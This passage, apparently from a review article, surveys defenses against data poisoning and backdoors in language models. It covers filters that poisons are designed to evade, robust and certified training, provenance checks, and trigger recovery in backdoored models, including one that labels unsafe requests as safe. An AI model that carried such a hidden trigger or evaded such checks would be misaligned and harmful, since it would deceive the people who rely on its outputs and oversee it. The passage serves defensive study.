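*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar failure for three other methods, which look for unusual text. Most configurations of these methods found no poisoned examples.

Checking the trained model can help when a data filter misses poisoned examples. In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026), a filter for text-summarization data removed 90.4% of ordinary poisoned examples but only 73.8% of those designed to evade it. A separate check on the trained models still identified every poisoned model.

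### Defenses that don't need to find the outliers

*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes defenses that clean the data before training from those that act during or after training. Robust training belongs to the second group and tries to limit the influence of any remaining poison. One such method is Sever, which filters training examples by their gradients. Its bound on the average clean gradient is proportional to √ε, so at 0.00016% contamination the bound is only about a thousandth of the gradients' standard deviation, ignoring constants. However, the bound does not cover the model's behavior on inputs that contain a trigger.

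Certified defenses come with a proof that a limited number of poisoned examples can't change a particular output. In a method by Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi, the defender divides the training data into separate parts, trains a classifier on each, and lets the classifiers vote. Each poisoned example can change only one vote. To withstand 250 of them, the winning answer needs a lead of more than 500 votes, which takes more than 500 models, each trained on less than 0.2% of the data. This guarantee depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their percentage, so it suits attacks where the number needed doesn't grow with the dataset. But training a large language model on so little of the data would severely reduce its quality.

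*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) presents what it calls the first certified guarantees for models that generate text, covering tasks including instruction following and software tool use.

Provenance checks show where data came from and whether anyone has altered them since. They can work even when the poisoned examples look normal. They are easier to apply to a fine-tuning dataset from a known supplier than to millions of web pages by unknown authors. Even a trusted supplier can pass on poisoned data, though. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining provenance checks with statistical checks on the whole dataset and audits of the trained model. In their tests, audits sometimes detected the attack but did worse when the behaviour appeared only after a trigger.

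Anthropic considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the poisoned data before the defender inspects the dataset and the model. Defenders lose part of that advantage if they can't see the data.

### When the training data are unavailable

Someone who downloads a finished model often has no access to its training data, so they can't run a covariance test on it. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored language models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, to study what a defender can still do. The defender has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no clean version to compare it with.

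The most successful way to recover a trigger was to try about 24,000 candidate tokens in test prompts and rank them by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. But Hughes and colleagues had put the trigger on the candidate list, so the result shows how well the method recognizes a trigger that a defender has thought to try. Methods that used the model's gradients to search for a trigger never recovered it. Instead, they found jailbreaks, which are inputs that bypass a model's safeguards without using the backdoor.

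Even a first-place ranking can be meaningless. In one model trained to label unsafe requests as safe, 97% of random candidate triggers produced the wrong label. Hughes and colleagues argue that a model this easy to manipulate is suspicious even if the defender never finds the trigger.
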